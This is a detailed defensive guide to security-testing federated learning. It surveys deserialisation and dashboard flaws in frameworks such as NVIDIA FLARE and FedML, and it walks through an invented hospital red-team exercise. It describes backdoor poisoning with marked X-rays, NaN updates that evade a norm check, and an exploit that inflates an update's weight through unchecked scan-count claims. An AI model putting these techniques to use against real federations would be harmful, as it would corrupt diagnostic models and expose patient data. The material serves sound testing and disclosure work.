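A benchmark can cover far more combinations than a human red team. BackFed's attacks and defences form 238 possible pairings, while the American red teams had seven systems in total. A benchmark can also repeat each pairing with different random seeds. Two red teams with the same system may find different flaws. If neither finds any, the system may be secure or the teams may have run out of time.

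But the benchmarks can only test systems that share a common structure. BackFed couldn't have tested the financial systems of 2023, which exchanged encrypted information about accounts instead of ordinary model updates. It also can't detect that a designer misunderstood which party was supposed to see the flag. To find that mistake, somebody has to check the design against the task's requirements.

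NIST's 2025 exercise falls between the two. Participants all attacked the same models and received comparable scores, and the data is public, so others can attempt the exercise too. But participants couldn't look for mistakes in the server's code or in how clients connected to it.

Human judgement is hard to reproduce, even with a fixed target. When Bertoli's original entry pointed to more than one client for the same plant, he chose one by looking at graphs of the probabilities. His paper replaces this step with a written rule, so running the published method may not exactly reproduce the leaderboard scores.

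## Software flaws and evidence from deployed systems

The server's software has to receive and decode each client's update before an aggregation rule can use it. An attacker can target that software instead of the model. Someone who took over the server this way could read updates or replace the model, and no robust aggregation rule would stop them.

### An update is also a message

A server typically handles an update in four steps:

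1. It checks who sent the message, usually with a digital certificate.
2. It decodes the message into numbers and settings, a step called deserialisation.
3. It checks that the result makes sense, for example that it has the right number of parameters.
4. It combines the update with the others.

The poisoning experiments in earlier sections all concern step 4, but a message can do harm before then. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so under plain averaging one client could turn the whole model into NaNs with a single update. A norm bound might not help, because every size comparison with NaN is false. A server that rejects updates with a size greater than 3 would let a NaN update through, but would reject it if the check were written to accept only updates with a size of at most 3.

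Flaws in step 2 can be worse. Python programs often store objects in a format called pickle, which includes instructions for rebuilding each object. Those instructions can run any code, so a malicious message can take over the server as soon as the server opens it. *Federated Computing* (2024), a survey of federated-learning systems, advises against pickle wherever some participants are untrusted. Of the 12 frameworks it compared, APPFL, Microsoft's FLUTE and IBM FL used pickle.

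The usual fix is a format that carries only data, such as JSON, or a decoder that accepts only a short list of safe object types. *Federated Computing* also mentions authenticating messages with a secret key. This blocks messages from outsiders but not from a hostile client, which has a valid key.

Clients face the same danger, because they have to open the model the server sends them. Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati (2026), in *A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning Systems*, found that older model formats without built-in protection are still widely used. Public model collections add to the risk, since a group that starts from a downloaded model could pass a malicious file to every member.

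### The NVIDIA FLARE flaws of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in FLARE. The first is in FOBS, a message format that FLARE uses. An attacker who sends a malicious FOBS message might be able to run code on the machine that decodes it, according to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), the flaw's official numbered public record. The flaw affects all FLARE versions before 2.7.2 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

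The attacker needs only low-level access, such as an ordinary user's. That requirement excludes outsiders in most software, but the attackers in federated learning's threat model are often participants who already have valid credentials. The record doesn't list which accounts can send such a message, so an operator should assume that any participating hospital can.

FLARE had flaws of this type before it relied on FOBS. Versions before 2.1.2 sent the certificate authority's credentials as pickle data, according to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022). A second pickle flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), affected versions before 2.1.4 and had a severity score of 9.8. By 2024, *Federated Computing* listed FLARE under FOBS, not pickle. The 2026 flaw shows that a safer format can still have an unsafe decoder, even though NVIDIA's security overview describes FOBS as "secure serialization".

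The second flaw of April 2026 is in the part of FLARE's web dashboard that manages users and logins. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8. This is higher than the first flaw's score because exploiting it requires no login; the two records' ratings are otherwise identical. In this class of flaw, the software looks up a record using an identifier that the user supplies, without properly checking that the user is entitled to see that record. The fix is to check permission on the server for every request.

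The selection calculations assume a fixed number of hostile clients, but an outsider who used the dashboard flaw to gain an administrator's powers might be able to add more.

The third flaw is a path traversal, in which a request makes the server open files outside the intended folder. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) reports that a remote user could read arbitrary files this way. On a federated-learning server, those files might include saved updates or keys.

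FLARE 2.7.2 fixes all three flaws, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's announcement. Each hospital or bank runs its own copy, so a tester should check the version at every site as well as on the server.

### Similar flaws in other frameworks

The table lists comparable flaws in other frameworks.

| Framework | Affected versions | Flaw | Severity | Fixed version |
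|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedML | Up to 0.8.9 | Unsafe decoding of messages to the server | 6.9 | None listed |
| FedML | Up to 0.8.9 | Path traversal in a message handler | 2.1 to 5.4 | None listed |
| PySyft | Up to 0.9.5 | Server runs users' approved code without isolation | 9.8 | None listed |
| vantage6 | Before 4.0.0 | Pickle as the default format | 5.5 | 4.0.0 |
| FATE | 0.1 to 1.4.2 | Attackers can read sensitive information during training | 7.5 | Not stated |

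The first FedML flaw closely resembles the one in FOBS. An attacker can exploit it over the network without an account, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), and FedML's developers didn't respond to the people who reported it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) lists no fix or workaround. Red teams that use FedMLSecurity, which is built on FedML, should therefore keep its server off any network that outsiders can reach.

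Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to deal with first. FedML's decoding flaw needs no login to exploit and has no listed fix, yet it scores 6.9 while the FOBS flaw scores 8.8. Different organisations assessed the two flaws under different versions of the scoring system. FedML's score is based on only limited damage, although OpenCVE gives the likely result as remote code execution, which would normally mean severe damage. A single flaw can also have several scores, and the record of FedML's path traversal at GCVE (2026) lists scores from 2.1 to 5.4.

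In PySyft, researchers send Python functions to an organisation that holds data, and the organisation's server runs them once someone there approves them. OSV's *GHSA-cfpg-c974-jfhq* (2026) reports that the software doesn't check this code for dangerous operations and runs it inside the server's own process. Approval is therefore the only safeguard, and a reviewer who misses one harmful line could give an attacker control of the whole server. Running the code in an isolated environment would limit the damage. The advisory's severity score of 9.8 assumes that the attacker needs neither an account nor anyone's help, but its description mentions both a low-privileged user and an approval. With those two conditions, the standard formula gives 8.0.

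vantage6, another framework for privacy-preserving federated learning, used pickle by default until version 4.0.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023). The FATE flaw, which Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Webank > Federated AI Technology Enabler* lists, was in the code for training decision trees jointly. It exposed information directly, so an attacker would not have needed gradient inversion.

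Flower and OpenFL, a framework that Intel promotes for hospitals and banks, appear to have no comparable CVE records. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a flaw gets a record only after someone finds and reports it. *Federated Computing* lists both as using Protocol Buffers, a format whose messages have fixed fields of declared types. Protocol Buffers are safer than pickle, but a field can contain raw bytes that other code then decodes. FLARE also uses Protocol Buffers, alongside FOBS.

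### Why a simulation can miss these flaws

In a single-process simulation, the client's code returns its update to the server's code as an object in memory. The simulation doesn't encode or decode the update as a network message, and it has no certificate to check. Simulators that use several worker processes do pass data between them, but the workers are trusted parts of one program. FLARE's dashboard has no role in training and needn't be running.

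A team could therefore run thousands of simulated rounds against Krum on a version of FLARE with all three flaws and not detect any of them. To test the message layer, the team needs a more realistic set-up, such as FLARE's proof-of-concept mode or Flower's deployment engine, preferably on an isolated network.

The team can then send malformed but harmless messages: one with too few parameters, one containing NaN, one with text in place of a number, and one far larger than any real update. The server should reject each one, record who sent it and continue the round. If it crashes, a single client can halt training, even if the crash leads to nothing worse. Fuzzing extends this test by automatically generating many slightly damaged messages.

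Comparing the installed software versions with public CVE records would have identified every flaw in the table above, and it takes much less time than a poisoning experiment.

### Defences that platforms supply

Chen and colleagues' comparison of 14 platforms suggests that developers have put more work into protecting clients' data than into protecting the model from clients. Twelve of the platforms offer differential privacy and 6 offer homomorphic encryption, but only IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower list a defence against poisoning. All three offer Krum. Chen and colleagues blame the complexity of the newer defences, the computation they require and the extra infrastructure that some need.

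Some entries are wrong or out of date. The comparison lists Flower only as a simulator, but Flower also supports deployment, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe it as suitable for real-world applications. The comparison has no security entry for FedML, although FedMLSecurity includes defences. It also omits FLARE and OpenFL.

Even after these corrections, only 4 of the 14 platforms, including FedML, have a robust rule. The comparison may also understate protection, because differential privacy for whole clients normally involves clipping their updates. A platform with that feature can block a greatly enlarged update even if its security entry is blank.

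A platform's defences aren't necessarily switched on. Flower's fed-poison-lab, for example, uses plain averaging unless the user selects the trimmed mean or Krum. Testers should read the deployment's configuration instead of relying on the platform's list of features.

### Limits on attackers in phone networks

In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues describe Google's federated learning system for phones. Participants are anonymous, so the server can't screen them by identity. It relies instead on Android's remote attestation, and the researchers claim only that this gives some protection against poisoning by compromised devices.

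Brendan McMahan and Abhradeep Thakurta reported in a 2022 Google blog post that training a Spanish keyboard model took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours, and the system used clipping and noise to provide differential privacy.

An attacker with one phone could have had little effect on this run, because the phone could supply only six or seven of the 13 million updates. If 0.01% of the updates were hostile, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for phones, there would be about 1,300 of them, or roughly two every three rounds. With clipping, each could move the average by no more than 1/6,500 of the maximum update size. In BackFed's main tests, one client in ten was hostile in each round on average, a share about 1,000 times higher.

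However, the limits depend on one another. In 2023, Google researchers reported that they had also used secure aggregation for two keyboard models. With secure aggregation, the phone has to clip its own update, and an attacker who defeated the attestation might be able to skip that step unless the system also required a proof of the update's size, like RoFL's. A red team should therefore test what happens when one safeguard fails.

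### Limits on attackers in groups of organisations

Hospitals and banks can identify their partners, so their systems rely more on controlling who joins. This does not stop every attack, because a hostile employee or a hacked computer at a trusted hospital would send updates under the hospital's valid identity. *Advances in APPFL* (2024) is therefore too optimistic in claiming that federations deal with security concerns "at their root" by admitting only trusted and known clients.

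OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview*, written for security reviewers, describes several technical limits:

- Both sides of every connection must prove their identity. The organisation that runs the server usually verifies each participant before issuing a certificate.
- The hospital's computer starts every connection and doesn't accept incoming ones, which gives outsiders less to attack.
- The server never sends executable code. Participants receive the training code in advance and can review it before it runs.

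The third limit removes one way for a hostile server to take over a hospital's computer, but the server can still send a model whose parameters make updates leak training data, because parameters aren't code. According to Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL*, the framework can also run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that helps shield data and models from the rest of the machine.

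NVIDIA FLARE gives each site control over its own security. A hospital, for example, can require noise on every update that leaves it, and the central server can't override that rule. NVIDIA's security overview also includes audit logs, checks for unsafe components and protected hardware. The overview lists model poisoning and backdoors among the main concerns, but none of the protections in its summary is a robust aggregation rule.

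Every site downloads the same model, so a backdoor planted by one hospital, or by someone who has taken over the server, reaches all of them. The overview concludes that with local control, no single point of compromise can affect the entire system. This may be true of the sites' own computers and policies, but not of the model they share.

These documents describe what the software can do. Two hospital groups running the same version of FLARE could have very different protection, depending on which features they turned on and how carefully they checked one another's identities.

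### What is known about real attacks

The poisoning and reconstruction attacks described so far took place in simulations, competitions or test systems, and none was a confirmed attack on a live federation. The Swedish regulator's objection to the heart-failure pilot also concerned a possible attack.

The public records of the software flaws contain a little evidence about whether attackers have exploited them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed no known exploitation of the FOBS or dashboard flaws on 29 April 2026, but NVIDIA had published them only one day earlier, which left little time for attackers to use the information or for victims to notice. For FedML's path traversal, GCVE reports that working attack code is public, which makes an attack easier but doesn't show that anyone has carried one out.

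A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, because many successful attacks would be hard to notice. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) points out that a server without access to clients' data has fewer ways to detect hostile behaviour. Backdoors barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a server's operator can run gradient inversion on a saved copy of an update without the client noticing. If a poisoned model gets worse, its operators may blame a faulty scanner or unusual patients.

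Operators who discover an attack may keep it private. A bank has little to gain from announcing that a partner corrupted its fraud detector, and a consortium might lose members if it disclosed an attack.

The absence of reported attacks is reasonable evidence that attackers aren't regularly destroying live models, but it is very weak evidence about how often they plant backdoors or reconstruct training data, because those attacks are less likely to become public. Suppose ten attacks ruined models, and each had a 50% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1%. If the ten attacks were backdoors, each with a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 82%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

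## Planning, running and reporting a full test

The case below is an illustration. The hospitals, their data and all the results are invented, but the attacks, defences and arithmetic are real.

Suppose 20 hospitals want to train a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". Together they hold 80,000 scans, with 800 at the smallest hospital and 12,000 at the largest. Training lasts 200 rounds, and every hospital takes part in each round unless its connection fails. The hospitals worry that an attacker might control one or two of them, so they hire a small red team before training on real patients' scans.

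### Permission and scope

The consortium's board can authorise attacks on a simulation and on its own server, but not on a hospital's computers, so any hospital whose machines or network the test will touch must also sign the authorisation. NVIDIA FLARE divides authority in the same way, with each site controlling its own authorisation. The team avoids collecting 20 signatures by working on copies of the client software.

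The written permission names the testers, the dates, the software versions and the person who can stop the test. It allows attacks on the aggregation code, the server software and simulated hospitals. It rules out clinical networks, patient records and tricking staff into revealing passwords.

It also forbids reconstruction attacks on updates from real patients' scans. The ban needs stating because the server's operator may already have such updates from a pilot and could easily treat them as test material. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. For the hospitals, that would mean protecting updates and trained models as carefully as the X-rays. The guidance mentions federated learning only as a privacy technique and doesn't discuss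 poisoned updates, so the hospitals have to work out for themselves how it applies to federated learning.

### Ranking the threats

On the first day, the team compares the installed software with public records of known flaws, since an attacker who can take over the server doesn't need to poison anything. The team then ranks the remaining threats by how easy they are to carry out and how much harm they could do.

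| Rank | Threat | What the attacker needs | Closest entry in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoor planted with altered scans | Write access to one hospital's image archive | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| 2 | Backdoor planted with a specially written update | Control of one hospital's training computer | Model poisoning (NISTAML.026) |
| 3 | Reconstruction of patients' scans | Access to updates on the server | Reconstruction (NISTAML.032) |
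| 4 | Sabotage of the model's accuracy | Control of one or two training computers | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011) |

The first threat might come from an employee who wants to bill insurers for needless treatment. The employee adds a small mark, similar to the metal letters radiographers place in the picture, to healthy patients' X-rays and labels those X-rays "urgent". The finished model then classifies any healthy scan with the mark as urgent.

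Altered data ranks above specially written updates because it needs less access, although it is less powerful. It also resembles the poisoning that has happened outside federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases, against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, in which people fed bad examples through an ordinary channel into a system that kept learning after its release. Sabotage ranks last because the hospitals would probably notice it. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance measures usually reveal this kind of attack, and that in federated learning it usually requires a large share of the clients.

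NIST's taxonomy addresses federated training more directly than the other official guidance here. Its section on model poisoning is mostly about federated learning and warns that attackers can design updates to get past robust aggregation. Its section on data reconstruction covers published statistics and finished models, but not updates. NIST's blog on privacy attacks covers both attacks on the updates and attacks on the finished model, and treats them separately. The hospitals need to test both. The numbers in the table help with cross-referencing, but a test report should also give the names. The publication page for Vassilev and colleagues notes an error on the page where the index of numbers begins.

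Hospital security staff may be more familiar with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020) covers altered scans and labels. Another entry, *Poison AI Model* (AML.T0018.000), includes any interference with a model's training, which is broad enough to cover a hostile update. Neither definition mentions federated learning, and D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link either technique to files, logs or other traces that a defender could monitor. The entries are useful as shared labels, but they don't help the team design a test.

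### Deciding what counts as a pass

The hospitals write down and date their pass criteria before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They can't copy the thresholds from NIST, because Vassilev and colleagues consider acceptable risk specific to each application and deliberately don't recommend a level.

| Property | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor effect | Rise in the share of marked routine scans that the model calls urgent, compared with an honest model | 5 points |
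| Stability | Largest such rise in any of the last 20 rounds | 10 points |
| Ordinary accuracy | Loss compared with honest plain averaging | 1 point without an attack, 2 with one |
| Accuracy at each hospital | Largest loss at any honest hospital without an attack | 3 points |
| False alarms | Share of rounds in which the server rejects the same honest hospital | 50% |
| Reconstruction | Reconstructed scans that a radiographer matches to the original, choosing from 10 | 9 of 50 |
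| Membership inference | Share of training scans identified, at a false alarm rate of 1% | 3% |

The first limit applies to the final model. The hospitals set it as a rise because even a model trained without an attack makes mistakes. The second limit covers the last tenth of training, the same period over which Chen and colleagues average their results. The hospitals apply this limit to the worst round instead of the average because they will release the model from a single round.

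The false alarm limit looks generous because one of the defences under test, Multi-Krum, keeps only some of the updates. If it keeps 13 of 20, it will reject the average hospital's update in 35% of rounds, even when every hospital is honest. A hospital whose updates it rejects much more often than that probably has unusual patients, and it contributes little to the model.

For the reconstruction test, guessing would match about 5 of 50 scans. The chance of matching 10 or more by luck is about 2%.

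A defence has to meet all the limits at once. Vassilev and colleagues advise measuring robustness alongside a system's other qualities, and note that a defence that improves one quality but worsens another isn't clearly better. The hospitals have settled this trade-off in advance by deciding how much accuracy they will give up.

### Matching the simulation to the hospitals

The team runs the server's actual aggregation code in the simulation. Each hospital reports how many urgent and routine scans it has and which scanners it uses. The team divides a public X-ray collection in the same proportions and adjusts contrast and sharpness to imitate the different scanners. Two honest hospitals have very unusual data because one treats only children and the other is a trauma centre where most scans are urgent.

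The attacker's strength depends on both the number of hostile hospitals and how many scans they hold, because the server weights each hospital by its number of scans. The four largest hospitals hold 12,000, 10,000, 8,000 and 6,000 scans.

| Hostile hospitals | Share of hospitals | Share of scans |
|---|---|---|
| The largest | 5% | 15% |
| The two largest | 10% | 28% |
| The four largest | 20% | 45% |

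The smallest hospital has only 1% of the weight, so a poisoning test with it as the attacker would be far too easy to pass. But it is the right target for the reconstruction test, because updates that combine fewer training steps are usually easier to invert. With batches of 32 scans, it takes 25 steps per round, compared with 375 at the largest hospital.

Dropouts also matter because they can raise the attacker's share of the group. In the pilot's logs, a hospital misses 8% of rounds. If hospitals drop out independently, five or more will be missing in about 2% of rounds, or roughly four times during training. An attacker will make sure to stay connected, so if five honest hospitals are missing, two hostile ones make up 13% of the group instead of 10%.

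Multi-Krum's settings may also stop working in those rounds. To withstand two hostile updates, Multi-Krum can keep at most 13 updates out of 20, but at most 8 out of 15. A server that always keeps 13 therefore loses the protection its operators expect when only 15 updates arrive. A simulation in which no clients drop out would not reveal this problem.

The team then checks the simulation against the pilot by comparing the accuracy curves and, with the hospitals' permission, the sizes of the updates. If the largest real updates are four times the size of the smallest, but the simulated ones differ by only half, the simulated data is too even. A defence that looks for unusual updates would then raise fewer false alarms in the simulation than in real use.

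Chen and colleagues similarly advise each system provider to measure poisoning risk with its own clients, participation rules and types of data. Their experiments concern large networks of devices, but the advice applies at least as well to 20 hospitals, which can simply ask one another what data they have.

### How many runs the test needs

The team selects six known attacks. Three are untargeted: label flipping, Min-Max and PoisonedFL. The other three plant a backdoor, through altered scans, model replacement or Neurotoxin. It tests them against plain averaging, norm clipping, the trimmed mean, and clipping followed by Multi-Krum. With the three attacker sizes in the table above and five random seeds, that makes

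$$6 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 360 \text{ runs}$$

The four defences also need honest runs with the same five seeds, which adds 20 runs. If each run takes three hours, all 380 would take about 48 days on one graphics card, or 6 days on eight.

Five seeds are enough to reveal an attack that usually works, but not to show that one fails. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with $n$ failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

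$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | The true success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Here, an attack succeeds in a run if it breaks one of the hospitals' limits. If it succeeds in 1 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be as high as 22%.

A rate of 14% isn't reassuring for a model that the hospitals retrain every three months. An attacker with a 14% chance of success at each retraining would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

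The team therefore uses the 360 runs only for screening. It repeats any important result with 20 new seeds and uses 59 seeds to test the final system against the strongest attack. Those 59 runs take about a day on eight cards.

The percentages apply only to the simulation and the attacks tested in it. A new seed changes the starting model, the division of the data and the dropouts, but every run uses the same public X-ray collection and attack code. If those X-rays are easier to classify than the hospitals' own, more runs won't correct the resulting error.

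### The honest baseline and the known attacks

The test starts with honest runs, in which no client attacks. Clipping followed by Multi-Krum lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is within the limit. But the server rejects the children's hospital's updates in 94% of rounds, and accuracy there falls by 9 points, so the defence fails two criteria even without an attack.

The board waits to see whether another defence can replace it. The table shows the worst results with two hostile hospitals, in percentage points.

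| Defence | Backdoor effect, one enlarged update | Backdoor effect, repeated updates | Accuracy loss from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92 | 88 | 41 |
| Norm clipping | 2 | 57 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Clipping, then Multi-Krum | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

The invented results follow the pattern that Dao and colleagues found in their real benchmark. A hostile hospital can send small updates in every round, so neither clipping alone nor the trimmed mean is suitable here.

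Only the combination with Multi-Krum passes. It fails with four hostile hospitals, as expected, because the team set it to withstand only two. Those runs are still useful because they show the board what will happen if more hospitals are hostile than it assumed.

### Attacks by people who know the defence

Vassilev and colleagues argue that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and that many new defences are tested less thoroughly as a result. Designers may also miss the same flaw in testing that they missed in design, so the hospitals pair an engineer who configured the server with an outside tester. The two have two weeks and access to the source code and all the settings. They record every attempt, including the failures, because one success in 3 attempts means something different from one in 300.

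They soon find a flaw in how the parts of the defence work together. The server clips the updates, selects 13 with Multi-Krum, and averages those 13, weighting each by the number of scans its hospital claims to have used. The server never checks these claims.

A hostile hospital can therefore send a mild backdoor update that Multi-Krum accepts, and claim to have a million scans. If the other 12 selected hospitals have 40,000 scans between them, the attacker gets 96% of the weight, compared with 23% if it had honestly reported its 12,000. In 20 runs with new seeds, the attack succeeds 19 times.

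Clipping and Multi-Krum both worked as designed. The flaw is in the hospitals' own server code.

To repair the flaw, the hospitals agree before training on how many scans each one has, and the server uses those numbers and ignores any later claim. It also limits each hospital to 10% of the weight. The two testers then attack the repaired version, since an attacker would adapt to the change.

The team runs the privacy tests alongside this work. Multi-Krum has to compare individual updates, so the hospitals can't hide them with ordinary secure aggregation. The simulated server therefore gives the attack code each update separately. The team attacks the smallest hospital in the first five rounds, when updates usually leak most. The radiographer matches 7 of 50 reconstructions to the right scan, which is within the limit and could easily be due to chance.

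The hospitals do not claim differential privacy. If they add it later, they will need to audit the claimed $\varepsilon$ with planted examples. Vassilev and colleagues point to a method that plants whole artificial clients and needs only one training run instead of many.

### Replaying the attacks on an isolated network

A simulation passes updates around in memory, so the team now repeats its three strongest attacks with the real server and client software. It runs the server and each hospital's client on separate virtual machines, on a network with no connection to the internet or to any hospital. The details depend on the framework. In OpenFL, the work could go as follows:

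1. The team tests the connections alone. According to OpenFL, versions from 1.9 onwards include a "no-op" workspace that connects each client to the server without training anything.
2. It runs 20 honest rounds with the same seeds as the simulation and compares the models. Tiny numerical differences are normal, but a clear difference in accuracy means that the simulation doesn't match the real pipeline.
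3. It runs the attacks from a modified client that holds a valid certificate.
4. It causes failures on purpose, for example by stopping the server in the middle of a round.
5. It gives the logs to an administrator who doesn't know which client was hostile and asks for its name.

The team should allow time for the fourth step, because OpenFL's clients keep trying to reconnect for as long as the server is down. This makes repairs easier, but the team should check that a restarted server doesn't count a hospital's update twice. The team should also try an expired certificate, and send an update in one hospital's name with another hospital's certificate. OpenFL opens a new encrypted connection for every request, so a client that sends thousands of requests a second might slow the server down. The team can measure this safely on its own network.

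In the invented case, the hospitals' framework counts an update twice after a restart, which doubles the attacker's weight in that round. The simulation couldn't have revealed this fault because a simulated server never restarts. OpenFL is not known to have this fault.

The fifth step shows whether the hospitals could respond to a real attack. NVIDIA's framework logs user commands and training events and can link them across sites, but the log shows only who sent an update, not whether it was harmful. The administrator would also need to know each update's size and whether the server accepted it.

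### Keeping the poisoned models contained

A test of this size can produce many harmful files. If the team saved the model from each of the last 20 rounds of all 380 runs, it would have 7,600 models, most from attacked runs. For an image network the size of ResNet-18, they would take up about 360 gigabytes. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on an ordinary accuracy test, so someone could mistakenly deploy one that was saved in the wrong folder.

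The team calculates its measurements during each run and saves only the models it needs for further attacks. It keeps these models on separate storage. No test machine has a password or network route to the store of models for clinical use, and that store accepts only models signed with a key that the testers don't have. Before the first attack, the team tries to copy a harmless dummy model into the clinical store and confirms that the attempt fails.

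Using public or synthetic scans limits the damage if something leaks. The team should still handle reconstructed images carefully, because public X-rays also show real people.

After the test, the team deletes the poisoned models and the reconstructions, including backup copies. It keeps the code, settings and seeds so it can recreate any run. NSA recommends erasing the encryption key or the storage blocks, or overwriting the data, before reusing or discarding a drive, and refers to NIST's guidelines, SP 800-88.

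The hospitals' weighting error affects only their own federation, but the flaw that counts updates twice is in a public framework that other federations may use. The team reports that flaw privately to the framework's maintainers, with the version number and the shortest sequence of steps that triggers it. The hospitals stop using the restart function in the meantime. The team also proposes a publication date, for instance in 90 days, because some maintainers, like FedML's, don't reply.

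### Writing the test report

The board needs to know which claims it can make about the system. For example, the evidence could support the statement "In 59 simulated training runs, an attacker who controlled the two largest hospitals and knew the defence never exceeded our limits." The report can add that, at 95% confidence, this attack's success rate in the simulation is below 5%. No test can justify the broader claim that the model is secure against poisoning.

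A useful report contains:

- the exact software versions, settings and date of the test
- the threat model, with the evidence for each assumption
- the pass criteria, the date the hospitals set them, and any later changes
- results for every combination of attack and defence, including attacks that failed
- the steps needed to repeat the strongest attack
- each repair, the person responsible for it, and the result of the retest
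- what the team didn't test.

The report should cover its assumptions as carefully as its results and make clear which are judgements and which come from data. The limit of two hostile hospitals is the board's judgement, while the 8% rate of missed rounds comes from logs. The report includes runs with four hostile hospitals so that readers can see what happens if the board is wrong.

The team didn't use the hospitals' real scans or try to break into a hospital. It assumed that the server sends everyone the correct model. It also didn't try property inference, in which an attacker estimates a fact about a whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have tuberculosis. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference, so adding noise later might not solve the problem.

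Someone could use the full report to attack the system, so the hospitals should give the attack steps only to the people who need them for repairs. They can share the assumptions, results and gaps widely.

### Repairing and testing again

No defence has solved the problem at the children's hospital. Bucketing might help, but it would also give hostile hospitals more influence. The board decides instead to train a separate model for children and restrict this one to adults. The federation now has 19 hospitals, and Multi-Krum can keep at most 12 updates, so the team has to measure everything again.

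| Property | Limit | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor effect, strongest attack | 5 points | 83 | 4 |
| Worst of the last 20 rounds | 10 points | 90 | 8 |
| Accuracy loss without an attack | 1 point | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy loss with an attack | 2 points | 38 | 1.4 |
| Worst loss at an honest hospital | 3 points | 9 | 2 |
| Rejections of one honest hospital | 50% of rounds | 94% | 46% |
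| Matched reconstructions | 9 of 50 | 7 | 6 |
| Training scans identified | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The repaired version passes narrowly. The server now rejects the trauma centre's updates in 46% of rounds, more often than any other hospital's, and a small change in its patients could push that rate over the limit.

The hospitals will also change the system after its release. NSA says organisations should verify and validate a model each time new data enters it. Taken literally, this would require a new test after every round of federated training, which isn't practical, so the hospitals could instead run a short test before each release, with the three strongest attacks, two attacker sizes and five seeds. Those 30 runs take about 12 hours on eight cards. A new aggregation rule, new weights or a new group of hospitals would require the full test, including another attempt by people who know the defence.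 A new version of the framework would require at least the short test and the replay on the isolated network.

Between tests, the hospitals should investigate both slow and abrupt changes in the model's performance, since either could come from an attack or from ordinary changes in their data. NSA suggests that slow changes probably come from the data and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack, but this is a poor rule for federated learning. An honest hospital can cause an abrupt change by installing a new scanner, and PoisonedFL makes small changes to the model that add up over many rounds.

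Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing before release worthwhile, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too much trouble for some attackers. They also advise organisations with a lot at stake to consider other measures. The top threat in this case, an employee who alters scans, shows why. The NSA recommends signing datasets and having anyone who changes the data sign the new version. The server never receives the scans and can't check them, so each hospital has to do this signing in its own archive. A signature shows who changed a label but not whether the new label is right. To check the new labels, the hospital could have a second radiologist review a random sample of the changes.
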